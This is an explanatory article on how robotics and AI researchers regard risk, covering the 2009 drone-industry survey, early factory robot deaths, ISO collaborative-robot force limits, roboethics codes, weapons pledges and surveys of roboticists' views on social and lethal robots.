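# Attitudes to risk among robotics and AI researchers: safety, ethics and overconfidence

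## What does it mean to call robot developers heedless of risk?

Roboticists are the researchers and engineers who design, build or program robots in universities and firms. Their machines can crush or run into people, and they also raise questions such as who is responsible for a robot's mistakes, what its cameras may record and whether it should carry a weapon. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face related questions about software that acts with little supervision. Critics have long complained that both groups seldom discuss the dangers of their work and trust their machines too much. This complaint is hard to test, partly because it combines several accusations.

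P. W. Singer, a scholar of modern war then at the Brookings Institution, made one version of the charge in *The Ethics of Killer Applications* (2010), which gives seven reasons why people find it hard to talk about the morality of new military technology. He discusses roboticists under one of these reasons, a disconnect between academic fields. A professor of robotics told Singer that discussing ethics "requires me to put on a philosopher's hat, which I don't have". Another professor, at a leading engineering school where Singer had given a talk, emailed to chastise him for "troubling" students "by asking them to think about the ethics of their work".

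Singer also cited a survey of the "top 25 stakeholders" in robotics, as identified by the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the trade body for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Sixty per cent answered "No" when asked whether they foresaw "any social, ethical, or moral problems" from the continued development of unmanned systems. Singer called this an "ostrich attitude".

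His explanation is milder than that phrase. He wrote that lawyers and philosophers find the design of a combat drone as daunting as engineers find moral argument, so each group stays within its own field. Robotics is also much newer than medicine, so a robotics student who wanted to act well had no professional code to consult, while a young doctor would have one. Engineers could be in this position and still care a good deal about the consequences of their work.

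### What the 2009 survey can show

Singer credits the survey to Kendall Haven in a footnote and dates its release to 27 October 2009, at an AUVSI event in San Diego. He does not say how many people replied, or give their names or jobs. If all 25 replied, 60% is 15 people, and Singer does not report what the other ten answered. If only ten replied, 60% is six people.

If all 25 replied and were a random sample from a large population of robotics leaders, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% who foresaw no problems would be about 41% to 77%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The result would therefore be consistent with either a minority or three quarters of that population foreseeing no problems. With ten replies, the interval would widen to about 31% to 83%.

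Those intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula accounts only for random sampling error and AUVSI chose the 25 stakeholders rather than drawing them at random. The association was large, with more than 7,000 members in 55 countries by 2012, according to ASIS International's *AUVSI Releases UAV Code of Conduct* (2012). "Stakeholders" could also include executives, officials and customers who have never built a robot, in which case the 60% does not describe roboticists. Treating the 25 as the whole group of interest would remove the sampling error, but the survey would then support no claim about people outside the list.

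The unmanned-vehicle industry was also a small part of robotics. According to FlightGlobal, AUVSI counted more than 2,000 unmanned aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan and more than 7,000 unmanned ground vehicles in military operations. By comparison, about one million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2009.

### Physical safety and wider ethics

The wording of the question matters as much as the sample. The question was about social, ethical and moral problems, so an engineer who worried every day about mid-air collisions could honestly have answered "No" if they considered collisions a technical problem.

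Physical safety concerns whether a machine injures someone or damages something. Wider ethics covers privacy, responsibility, weapons, the effect on jobs and who should have the technology at all. Most of the open questions Singer lists belong to wider ethics, including whose research money to accept, which customers to refuse and who should own the data robots gather.

The same industry was fairly frank about physical safety, which a critic relying only on the survey would miss. Engineers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, listed the obstacles to flying unmanned aircraft among ordinary air traffic. The aircraft had a poor reliability record, no certification standards and no affordable system for avoiding aircraft without transponders. The subject also came up at AUVSI's own show in Washington in August 2009, two months before the survey's release.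 McHale (2009), in *UAVs sharing civilian airspace*, reported that David Vos of the avionics company Rockwell Collins argued there for managing air traffic in advance instead of reacting to problems such as collision avoidance.

### Four charges

The word "heedless" covers at least four charges, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

The charge of silence is that researchers do not discuss risk. It is the easiest charge to check, because discussion leaves records in conference programmes, journals and course lists, and finding none there would support the charge. Such records exist for military robots around 2009. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, held a US Army grant to study the ethics of lethal robots. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists 26 talks and panels between April 2007 and October 2009,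 including a panel on the ethics of unmanned systems in combat at the same AUVSI conference in August 2009. Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* contains interviews with the roboticists Arkin, George Bekey and Gianmarco Veruggio, as well as with Singer. Researchers were therefore not completely silent, but these records do not show that discussion was common, since a few willing speakers could account for many panels.

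The remark about the philosopher's hat is weaker evidence of silence than it first appears, because the speaker has worked on robot ethics. In his notes, Singer identifies him as Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed in October 2006. Nourbakhsh told Singer that the conversation was difficult, but he still took part in it. He has taught a course on ethics and robotics and written a guide to help other instructors teach it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of military robots, lists robot ethics as one of his fields (ICRAC, *Illah Nourbakhsh*). In April 2018 Carnegie Mellon University (2018) named him the first holder of a chair in ethics and computational technologies.

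Indifference means not caring. Since nobody can observe caring directly, the best evidence comes from cases where researchers ignore a danger they could easily attend to. Willingness to give something up for safety would be evidence against indifference. The emailed complaint about troubled students looks like indifference, but Singer quotes only a few words of it, and its writer may have thought ethics important but a visiting speaker the wrong person to raise it. Not every researcher reacted to Singer that way. Malcolm MacIver of Northwestern University was working for a US military research agency and a television series when he met Singer. In his *Guest Post*, MacIver gives that meeting as the immediate reason he wrote about robots and morality.

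The charge of inaction is that researchers care about a risk but do not act on it. Someone who cares about a risk cannot also be indifferent to it, so a critic who alleges both inaction and indifference must mean different people or different risks. Showing inaction requires evidence that someone was concerned about a risk, had the power to act on that concern, and did nothing. A delayed product or a cancelled test would be evidence against the charge.

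To call engineers overconfident is to criticise their judgement. They may be talkative, conscientious and busy with safeguards, and still believe a machine is more reliable than it is. The test is calibration, the match between how sure forecasters are and how often they are right. A group is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and overconfident if they happen only half the time.

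Haven's question asked what people *foresaw*, so a "No" was a forecast that can be compared with later events. In July 2012, less than three years after the survey, AUVSI issued a code of conduct in response to growing public worry about privacy. In August 2013 the anti-war group Code Pink disrupted a keynote address at AUVSI's conference, as Robohub's *AUVSI conference brings robots to drone debate epicenter* (2013) reported. Those who had answered "No" had at least misjudged the public. On this reading the survey is better evidence of poor foresight than of indifference, although a single question that didn't ask for probabilities can't show how well calibrated the respondents were.

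### Stated and revealed concern

The 2012 code also shows why people's statements about risk need to be checked against their actions. Stated concern is what people say about risk in surveys, interviews, letters and papers, while revealed concern is how much weight they give it in decisions about money, staff, testing and release.

AUVSI's *Code of Conduct* (2012) offers recommendations on safety, professionalism and respect to those who design, test and operate unmanned aircraft. It partly filled the gap that Singer had complained of. It also states that following it will "accelerate public confidence in these systems". Paul McDuffee, an AUVSI director who helped draft the code, told reporters that the industry had "a public relations problem", according to *Conduct code for unmanned aircraft is unveiled* (2012). A code written to reassure the public may still make flying safer, but to find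 out, one would need to know whether members changed their training, grounded aircraft or turned down work because of it.

One way to gauge researchers' concern about risk is to look at how much they budget for it. The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence all human DNA, set aside 5% of its annual budget for the ethical, legal and social implications of its work. Singer held this up as a model and wrote that very few other fields did anything similar. The comparison is a little unfair to robotics, which has no single budget from which to set aside a share.

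Funding choices are also evidence of how researchers regard risk. Nourbakhsh's laboratory accepts no defence money because he wants to build robots that people will use, not weapons that he hopes nobody will need, as he explained in CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology*. His refusal is stronger evidence of concern than a questionnaire could give. But local foundations fund his work, and a colleague without such backers would give up far more by refusing. Decisions reflect people's circumstances as well as their values, so a company that hires safety engineers because a regulator requires them reveals little about its own priorities.

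### Which developers?

Critics often speak of "roboticists" or "AI researchers" as one body, but the people they mean work in several communities.

Industrial roboticists make the arms that weld, paint and lift in factories. Workplace safety law applies to their machines, and long experience of accidents has led them to adopt functional safety, the engineering practice of finding hazards and showing that a machine's protective functions reduce them to an accepted level. Academic roboticists rely largely on grants and build prototypes, most of which stay in the laboratory. Social roboticists make robots that talk with people, often children or older people, or keep them company. These robots are usually too light to do much physical harm, and the concerns are more about privacy, deception and emotional attachment.

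Military roboticists work to government requirements and under the laws of war. *Robotic watercraft make a big splash at the unmanned vehicle show*, a review of the 2009 AUVSI show, found that the unmanned-vehicle industry was "largely driven by government requirements", including civilian ones. Four years later, Robohub still described the industry as heavily dependent on defence and law enforcement.

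Developers of self-driving cars test on public roads, among drivers and pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and a single failure can kill. Humanoid robots have a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs. A two-legged machine may fall when its motors stop, so cutting the power, the usual remedy for a factory robot arm, can create a new hazard. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell software. Critics fear harms from it such as misuse by criminals or the loss of human control, which have a much shorter accident record than the harms from cars or factory machines.

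These communities share people and funders. Arkin told an interviewer for Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, that he had worked with manufacturers, had advised Sony for ten years on its pet robot Aibo and, "as any normal American professor in robotics", had received considerable funding from the Department of Defense. Robohub noted that iRobot moved into civilian products after defence agencies had funded its basic research. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist whom Singer quotes, thought that such funding changes academics in small steps. But communities that share funders can still have different laws and different experience of accidents. A good injury record in car factories is no evidence about a humanoid start-up, and 25 stakeholders picked by the unmanned-vehicle trade body do not represent the views of people who build factory arms.

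### Heedless compared with whom?

Calling robot developers heedless also requires a standard of comparison, and the 2009 survey has none. Leading figures in civil aviation or medical devices might have answered "No" just as often. If so, the answers reflect a habit of engineers in general rather than one specific to robotics.

Insiders may judge risk-taking by a very different standard from outsiders. In the year of Singer's article, Carreno, Galdorisi and colleagues (2010), staff at a US Navy laboratory, regretted the Navy's "thoroughly risk-adverse culture" in *Autonomous Systems* and urged it to place "big bets" on autonomous vehicles. They preferred a "pretty good" robotic vessel at once to a nearly perfect one in five years. They seem to have meant mainly the risk of backing a technology that disappoints, while Singer meant moral and political harm, so both criticisms could be true of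 the same community.

Roboticists' attitudes to risk can also be compared with the public's. Arkin's project, for example, surveyed roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and ordinary citizens about lethal robots. A gap between roboticists and the public would not show which group had judged the danger correctly, since specialists can grow used to likely accidents, and laypeople can fear ones that are unlikely to happen.

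Whether developers are heedless also depends on how large the danger is, and on what dangers robots remove. According to Department of Defense figures cited by Carreno and colleagues, ground robots had found or neutralised more than 15,000 improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan by October 2008. An engineer thinking of those bombs might weigh the risks of unmanned systems quite differently from a philosopher thinking about the next war. For a factory arm, an inspector can compare injuries with hours of operation and judge whether the precautions are adequate. No such record exists for the most powerful future AI systems. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous those systems will be, and anyone who calls their developers heedless has already taken a position in that dispute.

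## How did robotics come to discuss safety and ethics?

People in robotics have discussed danger in two settings, which for decades had little to do with each other. By the late 1970s safety engineers were studying robot arms that crushed workers. Roboethics got its name only in 2004, when roboticists and philosophers met to talk about the wider effects of the technology. The term refers to the ethics of the people who design, build and use robots, not to ethics programmed into robots. The safety engineers' work led to standards with force limits that a technician can check with a gauge, while roboethics led mostly to principles, which few roboticists have any duty to follow.

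### Deaths in factories

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, is the first person known to have died in a robot accident. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) recounts that in January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack because the robot that fetched parts from it was too slow. The one-ton machine kept running and struck him on the head. His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

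Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, died in July 1981 when a robot pinned him against another machine. The robot had a safeguard called an interlock, which would have cut the power if Urada had opened the barrier around it, but he climbed over the barrier instead.

Engineers had begun to study such accidents before either man died. Sugimoto examined 18 Japanese robot accidents in 1977 and found that unauthorised entry into the robot's reach was an important factor. In Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, Japanese safety researchers applied fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They wrote that robots had not been reliable enough. In Britain a machine-tool trade association and the Health and Safety Executive drew up guidance on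 factory robots, according to the newspaper report *Beware of robots!*

The best-documented early case happened in the United States on 21 July 1984, when an experienced machine operator at a small car-parts supplier walked or climbed into the reach of a working robot, perhaps to clear away scrap metal. The robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", put there to stop the arm from swinging out of control. It stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) investigated the death for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, they concluded that the man's own behaviour may have been the major factor. His trainers and colleagues had warned him to stay out, and the investigators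 noted that experienced operators may become bored or overconfident.

That conclusion is generous to the people who designed the workplace. The safety rail had gaps of 19 and 32 inches beside it, the larger one wide enough to walk through. Neither the victim nor the managers had recognised the pole as a hazard. The robot also lacked software to back away from an obstruction, though one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. Sanderson and colleagues complained that researchers had done much to make robots accurate and dependable, while "considerably less effort and attention" had gone to worker safety. They gave no budgets to support this, but it is an early version of the charge of inaction, made by safety specialists.

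The government responded five months after the accident with NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), which recommended fences with interlocked gates, backed up by sensors. The following year the International Labour Organization blamed most robot accidents on human error but urged designers to build in protection, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

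Record-keeping was much worse. The CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, described the 1984 death as the first documented in the country (CDC, 1985), although a Michigan jury had decided the Williams case in 1983. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) correctly dates the first death to 1979. But there was still no separate injury code for robots, so Layne, who also works for NIOSH, searched descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and found 41 deaths in 26 years. The true number could be higher, because some descriptions might mention only a machine.

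At least 24 of those 41 people died during maintenance on the robot, often while someone was clearing a jam or looking for a fault. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) also found that maintenance and inspection were the most common reasons for robot accidents in Japan. A fence protects people well while production runs smoothly, but somebody has to go inside the fence when production stops.

### How a safety standard works

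The robot industry had begun writing its own safety rules by 1984, when the Robotic Industries Association, an American trade body, proposed a national standard that required safeguards to match the hazard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 1992. It now has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, the firms that install robots in a workplace. Both parts are needed because the danger a robot arm poses depends partly on what it carries, which may be a sponge in one factory and a blade in another.

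Fences suited robots that worked alone, but manufacturers then began to sell robot arms for use beside people. In 2016, ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways for robots and people to share a space: the robot can stop when someone enters, move only when a worker guides it by hand, slow down to keep a safe distance, or limit the force of any contact. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated this material, set out functional safety requirements in more detail and added cybersecurity. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that help people move, and machines that carry people. ISO has not yet published a dedicated standard for robots that must balance to stay upright.

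All of these standards rely on a risk assessment method taken from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. Suppose an integrator wants a robot arm to pass metal brackets to a worker at a bench, with no fence between them. The integrator first describes how far the arm reaches, what it carries and who comes near it. The description must include foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a stuck bracket. The integrator then lists the hazards, such as the arm hitting the worker's chest as she leans forward or trapping her hand against the bench.

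For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly the worker could be hurt, how often she is exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether she could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the integrator has to try remedies in a fixed order. Design changes come first, such as a lighter arm or a bench that leaves no place to trap a hand. Safeguards such as distance sensors come next. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if people follow them. The integrator then assesses the altered workplace again, since a safeguard can create a new hazard, as the safety pole did in 1984.

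ISO/TS 15066 turns part of this into arithmetic. It gives limits for 29 places on the body, drawing on research into when pressure begins to hurt. For both the chest and the hand, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps the person, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The specification treats the body as a spring and calculates the highest safe speed as

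v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The term μ combines the masses of the body part and the robot: 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot). The robot's mass here means half the mass of its moving parts plus its load.

Suppose the arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, which gives it an effective mass of 12 kg. The specification's values for the chest are 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre, so μ is about 9.2 kg and the speed limit is about 0.58 metres per second, less than half of walking pace. For the hand, which is much lighter, the same calculation allows about 1.35 metres per second. An integrator who could rule out contact with the chest could therefore run the arm more than twice as fast, which is a commercial reason to be optimistic about where workers will stand. The trapped hand needs a separate check against the 140-newton limit, and a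 sharp bracket may exceed the specification's pressure limits at a much lower force.

Functional safety concerns whether the force limiter itself will work. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required safety functions to keep working after any single fault, and to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. For a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one dangerous failure every 500 years.

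ISO cannot force anyone to follow its standards, but governments can give manufacturers a legal reason to do so. European Union machinery law requires a risk assessment, and a machine built to an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This makes the factory standards better evidence of changed practice than a statement of values, but weaker evidence of concern.

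### Roboethics

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" for a symposium he chaired in January 2004 at Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo. Fiorella Operto helped to organise the symposium, where roboticists spent two days with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then paid for a project to map the field's ethical problems, which led to a workshop in Genoa in early 2006. More than 50 people contributed to the resulting roadmap, according to Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*.

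The roadmap covered about the next ten years and left out robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. Veruggio wanted designers of home robots to make sure that investigators could trace a robot's decisions afterwards, and he warned that criminals might take control of one. He also thought that no country should decide alone whether to give robots a "license to kill".

Veruggio was just as critical of his own colleagues, complaining that roboticists often spread legends about superior machines themselves, out of "narcissism" or a wish to sound like philosophers. He proposed putting a star after any human quality attributed to a robot, so that a robot's intelligence would be written as "intelligence*". The notation did not catch on, but it shows that a leading roboticist was worried about exaggerated claims long before the present interest in humanoid robots.

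Other groups soon wrote codes too. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's engineering research, brought together experts who drafted five principles. The experts held that people, not robots, are responsible agents, that robots should be safe and secure, and that designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users. They also opposed robots designed mainly to kill, except in the interests of national security. In 2014 Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Don Howard, a philosopher, proposed a code for human-robot interaction that was more specific to the laboratory. They asked researchers to think about users' emotional attachment to robots, and about experiments in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act alone.

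BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, came out in 2016, with a revised edition in 2023. It brought the two histories together by applying the factory method to wider ethics. A designer lists ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or addiction, then estimates the risk of each and looks for ways to reduce it. But deception has no measurable limit equivalent to the 140-newton one, so two careful designers could assess the same talking toy and reach different answers.

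The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in the field, already had a technical committee on roboethics. In 2019 the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guideline that drew on more than 250 experts. It later produced a standard on transparency, which covers, among other things, how a robot can explain its actions to users and accident investigators.

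### Long-term AI and weapons

AI researchers held a comparable discussion in 2008–09, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In their interim report, the members were generally sceptical that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They nevertheless wanted more research into how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. The panel's discussion counts against the charge that researchers were silent about extreme risks, but they may still have been overconfident in thinking those risks unlikely.

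Far more people took a public position on weapons. In July 2015, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations about the same danger, including Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots, a leading maker of robot arms that work beside people. The founders made a more cautious request, asking governments to find a way to protect civilians and prevent an arms race.

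In October 2022, six robot companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". The pledge is better evidence of revealed concern than either letter, because keeping it could mean turning down sales, while someone who never meant to build weapons gave up little by signing a letter.

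The pledge had limits. The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They set up no outside body to check their conduct, and a customer can still mount a gun on a robot after buying it. The companies also argued that armed robots would damage public trust in their products, so the pledge served business as well as safety, as the drone industry's code of 2012 had.

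### Who wrote the codes, and who uses them?

Roboticists do discuss risk, as this history and Arkin's talks and panels on military robots show. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that leading conferences and the field's standard handbook have regularly included ethics. But the same people appear again and again. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, helped to write both the EPSRC principles and BS 8611, then led the IEEE group on transparency. Raja Chatila chaired the IEEE initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design* and is also an author of the 2025 roadmap.

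The 2025 roadmap came out of a week-long seminar in September 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Only two of its 31 authors gave company addresses, one at Johnson & Johnson and the other at the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics. The group acknowledges that most of its members come from wealthy Western countries and that the roadmap does not cover law. A document like this can show what engaged academics think, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer at a robot start-up thinks.

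Counting signatures is much easier than establishing whether anyone uses the principles or standards. A company can follow BS 8611 or ignore it without telling anyone, and nobody inspects for compliance with the EPSRC principles. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the report of the Dagstuhl seminar, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues wrote that almost twenty years after Sanremo there was still "no agreed route to achieving responsible robotics", and sometimes little agreement on what responsibility meant. Participants chose some of the values on their list by repeated votes.

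The published roadmap lists the teaching of responsible robotics and indicators of the field's progress among the more urgent gaps. Without such indicators, no one can tell how far the codes have changed roboticists' work. Slow uptake doesn't prove indifference, however, because companies face much less pressure to act on some harms than on others. If a robot crushes a worker, the company can expect an inspection and perhaps a lawsuit, but it can expect neither if a child becomes attached to a robot.

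Researchers face pressures of their own, which the roadmap illustrates with an example about how a self-driving vehicle works out where it is. One system is right 99% of the time but detects none of its errors. Another is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors. The less accurate system makes undetected errors only about 0.1% of the time (10% × 1%), compared with 1% for the other. Araiza-Illan and colleagues nevertheless think the more accurate system is much more likely to earn a paper in a top journal or conference. The example is a little one-sided, because a vehicle using the less accurate system would have to slow down or ask for help about a tenth of the time, when it detected an error. But if they are right about publication, even a careful roboticist can advance professionally by building overconfident systems.

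The roadmap also calls for lawmakers, regulators and the profession to create a way to report irresponsible incidents and practices. According to the roadmap, this is expected to take longer than the teaching. Factory accident records have a similar gap.

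## What do roboticists say about risk when they are asked?

Codes of ethics and open letters record the views of people who chose to write or sign them, while surveys can also reach roboticists who have done neither. In three academic surveys, many respondents named specific risks from robots, but they disagreed about how serious the risks were and who should deal with them. Respondents could express concern without having to act on it, and the samples were small or made up of volunteers.

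### Whether social robots are dangerous

Fleres, Veling and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative Robo-Ethics*, surveyed 57 people at four European laboratories. In 2017 Antonio Fleres, a philosopher, spent three months at a British laboratory that specialised in social robots. In 2018 he spent three to four months at a French research department that designed them, and in 2019 he visited two Italian laboratories for a day each. The respondents ranged from master's students to full professors and included employees of a French robot company. Three quarters considered themselves robotics researchers.

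The questionnaire included the question, "Do you think that social robots can pose real risks for humans?" Of the 57 people, 47% said yes, 39% said no and 14% gave no answer, or 27, 22 and 8 people. Fleres and colleagues wrote that a majority had answered no, but by their own figures neither answer had a majority and more people said yes than no.

Respondents' written explanations make the split look less sharp. Several accepted that robots carry risks but thought them no worse than those of knives, cars or smartphones. One asked how a robot that can only talk could compare with an automated 36-ton truck. Fleres and colleagues called such reasoning naive and saw it as a way of making risks seem normal. That is a little harsh, because a safety engineer would also want to know how much damage each machine could do. But the comparison with a truck leaves out wider ethical concerns, such as other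 respondents' worries that robots would record private data or that lonely people would come to prefer robots to human company.

Fleres and colleagues sorted the explanations into four positions. The first is that social robots pose no real risk and ethics is irrelevant to robotics research. The second is that ethics is useful because it makes the public more willing to accept robots. The third is that ethics is essential to the field, and the fourth is that roboticists should behave ethically simply because everyone should. Fleres and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, and their sorting is loose in places. They quote "Rachel" (a pseudonym) as an example of the first position, although she answered "Yes" and called the dangers of hacking and invasion of privacy "immediate and under acknowledged".

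Of the respondents, 33% said they had faced an ethical dilemma during their careers and 63% said they had not. Fleres and colleagues considered 33% high, since dilemmas ought to be exceptional. The 63% could just as easily mean that many respondents had failed to notice dilemmas, because people who missed one would give the same answer as people who never faced one. The master's students had also had little time to encounter any.

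The survey also asked whether programmers are responsible for what their robots do. Most respondents (62%) thought several parties share the responsibility, and only 15% placed it mainly on themselves. Factory standards also divide duties between manufacturers and integrators, so this answer need not be an evasion. But sharing responsibility makes it easier to assume somebody else has dealt with a danger. One respondent, "Erik", gave an answer that suggests overconfidence more than indifference. He expected the law to regulate robots that companies develop, and thought robots confined to research "could never be a real risk for humans".

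The main weakness of the study is that Fleres gave a seminar before he handed out the questionnaire. The seminar covered a 2016 proposal to the European Parliament that included a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers and a new legal status, "electronic person", for the most sophisticated robots. It included criticisms of the proposal, and 56% of the respondents had never heard of the proposal before. Afterwards, the great majority opposed electronic personhood, but few gave a specific reason. They may have reached that view themselves or picked it up from the speaker minutes earlier. The seminar is less likely to have influenced their answers about risk, although a talk on ethics would have brought risks to mind.

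Many respondents distrusted policymakers, whom they thought ignorant about robots or too fond of science fiction. Yet Fleres and colleagues reported broad support for making a code of conduct compulsory, though they gave no percentage. "Jason" asked, "why should robotics research be allowed to be unethical?" Support for binding rules is stronger evidence of concern than agreement that ethics matters, because roboticists would have to follow the rules.

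### Noticing problems in a rescue

Someone who never notices a problem will not report it in a survey, so researchers also study ethical sensitivity, the ability to notice an ethical issue and give it weight. Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, invited 29 first-year doctoral students at the University of Genoa to take part, and 21 accepted. The students read an interactive story about a drone expert who joins the rescue work after an earthquake. The private company that paid for the expert's drone, which can land on water, keeps pressing for its use in real missions.

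The story included four vignettes, or short descriptions of situations. After each one, the students wrote whether they saw an ethical concern and, if so, what it was. Their earlier choices in the story determined which vignettes they saw, so not everyone saw all four.

| Situation | Students who saw an ethical concern |
|---|---|
| Taking a drone with usability and battery problems to real rescues | 20 of 21 |
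| Offering the rescue commander water landings, with which the team has little experience | 9 of 13 |
| Forgetting the spare generators and thinking of borrowing one from the firefighters | 2 of 5 |
| Filming an area where casualties may appear, then looking for press coverage | 19 of 21 |

All 20 students who saw a problem with the unready drone mentioned risk, safety or harm, but only four also mentioned pressure from the company that paid for it. This is a serious gap, because commercial pressure is one of the likelier reasons a real laboratory would deploy a drone too early. Ten of the 19 students who commented on the filming merely repeated the vignette's statement that the team must protect civilians' privacy. Eight students commented on the search for press coverage, and seven of them disapproved. One asked, "Is this the right moment to advertise my team's work?"

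The number of students who saw a concern fell from 20 of 21 in the first vignette to 9 of 13 in the second, although both involve an immature technology. Only one student had seen no concern in the first, so at least three of the four who saw none in the second had recognised the earlier problem. The fall is therefore not simply the result of a different group of students reaching the second vignette. The second vignette added a commander who knew about the uncertainty and could refuse. One student argued that the commander had the pros and cons and could decide. That is reasonable if the commander knows enough to judge, but another student pointed out that the team had not tested the drone enough for anyone to make a good decision.

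Battistuzzi and colleagues acknowledged that the word "ethical" in their question may have prompted students to find a problem. The story also opened by explaining what an ethical issue is. Engineers at work get no such prompts, so 20 of 21 probably overestimates how many would notice the problem unaided. But the scoring may have missed some ethical awareness. One student counted as seeing no concern in the second situation wrote that the engineer must explain the harms and benefits and be honest with the commander.

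Few of these students had any earlier training in ethics, three of the 21 according to the paper's text and four according to its table. The task also required only a written answer. A student who recognises a sponsor's pressure in a written exercise may still give in to it when the sponsor pays their salary.

### Robots that kill

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, the roboticists Moshkina and Arkin surveyed people about the use of lethal robots in war. They advertised the survey in the newsletter and magazine of a professional robotics society, at robotics conferences and in the general press, and closed it in October 2007. Of the 430 people whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 234 said they had experience of robotics research, so their answers can be compared with those of other groups.

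Respondents to the survey judged whether it was acceptable for a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot to take human life in four situations, such as open warfare on foreign territory. The autonomous robot would make its own decisions, including when to use lethal force. On average, 65% of the roboticists accepted killing by a soldier, 54% by a robot under a soldier's control and 31% by an autonomous robot. The public was even more reluctant to accept killing by autonomous robots.

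| Share of each group, in per cent | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an autonomous robot taking human life (average of four situations) | 31 | 44 | 45 | 25 |
| Want higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers | 67 | 58 | 62 | 70 |
| See a significant risk to civilians | 69 | 58 | 74 | 67 |
| Hold the designer significantly responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal error | 71 | 72 | 70 | 75 |
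| Think robots would make wars easier to start | 67 | 62 | 61 | 74 |

On most of these questions the roboticists answered more like the public than like the military group. They also put a good deal of blame on their own profession. When a soldier controlled the robot, 42% held the designer significantly responsible, and this rose to 71% when the robot was autonomous. These figures are compatible with Fleres's survey, in which 15% placed responsibility mainly on themselves, because Moshkina and Arkin let people blame several parties at once, and 79% of the roboticists also held senior military authorities significantly responsible.

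These respondents sound much more worried than those in the 2009 trade-association survey. But Moshkina and Arkin surveyed different people and asked about particular dangers, which are easier to recognise than "problems" in general.

The survey applied the label "robotics researcher" loosely, to anyone who claimed research experience in the field. A quarter of the 234 researchers did not report significant experience with robots. About 63 of them (27%) also had military experience and made up half of the military group. The table therefore counts these people in both groups, so it probably understates the differences between the professions.

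Roboticists' answers also differed considerably by where they were raised. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), those raised in the United States averaged 2.4 on whether it was acceptable for soldiers and robots to take life in the four situations. Those raised elsewhere averaged 3.3, slightly on the disagreeing side of neutral. Americans made up 52% of the roboticists, so a sample with fewer of them would probably have looked more cautious.

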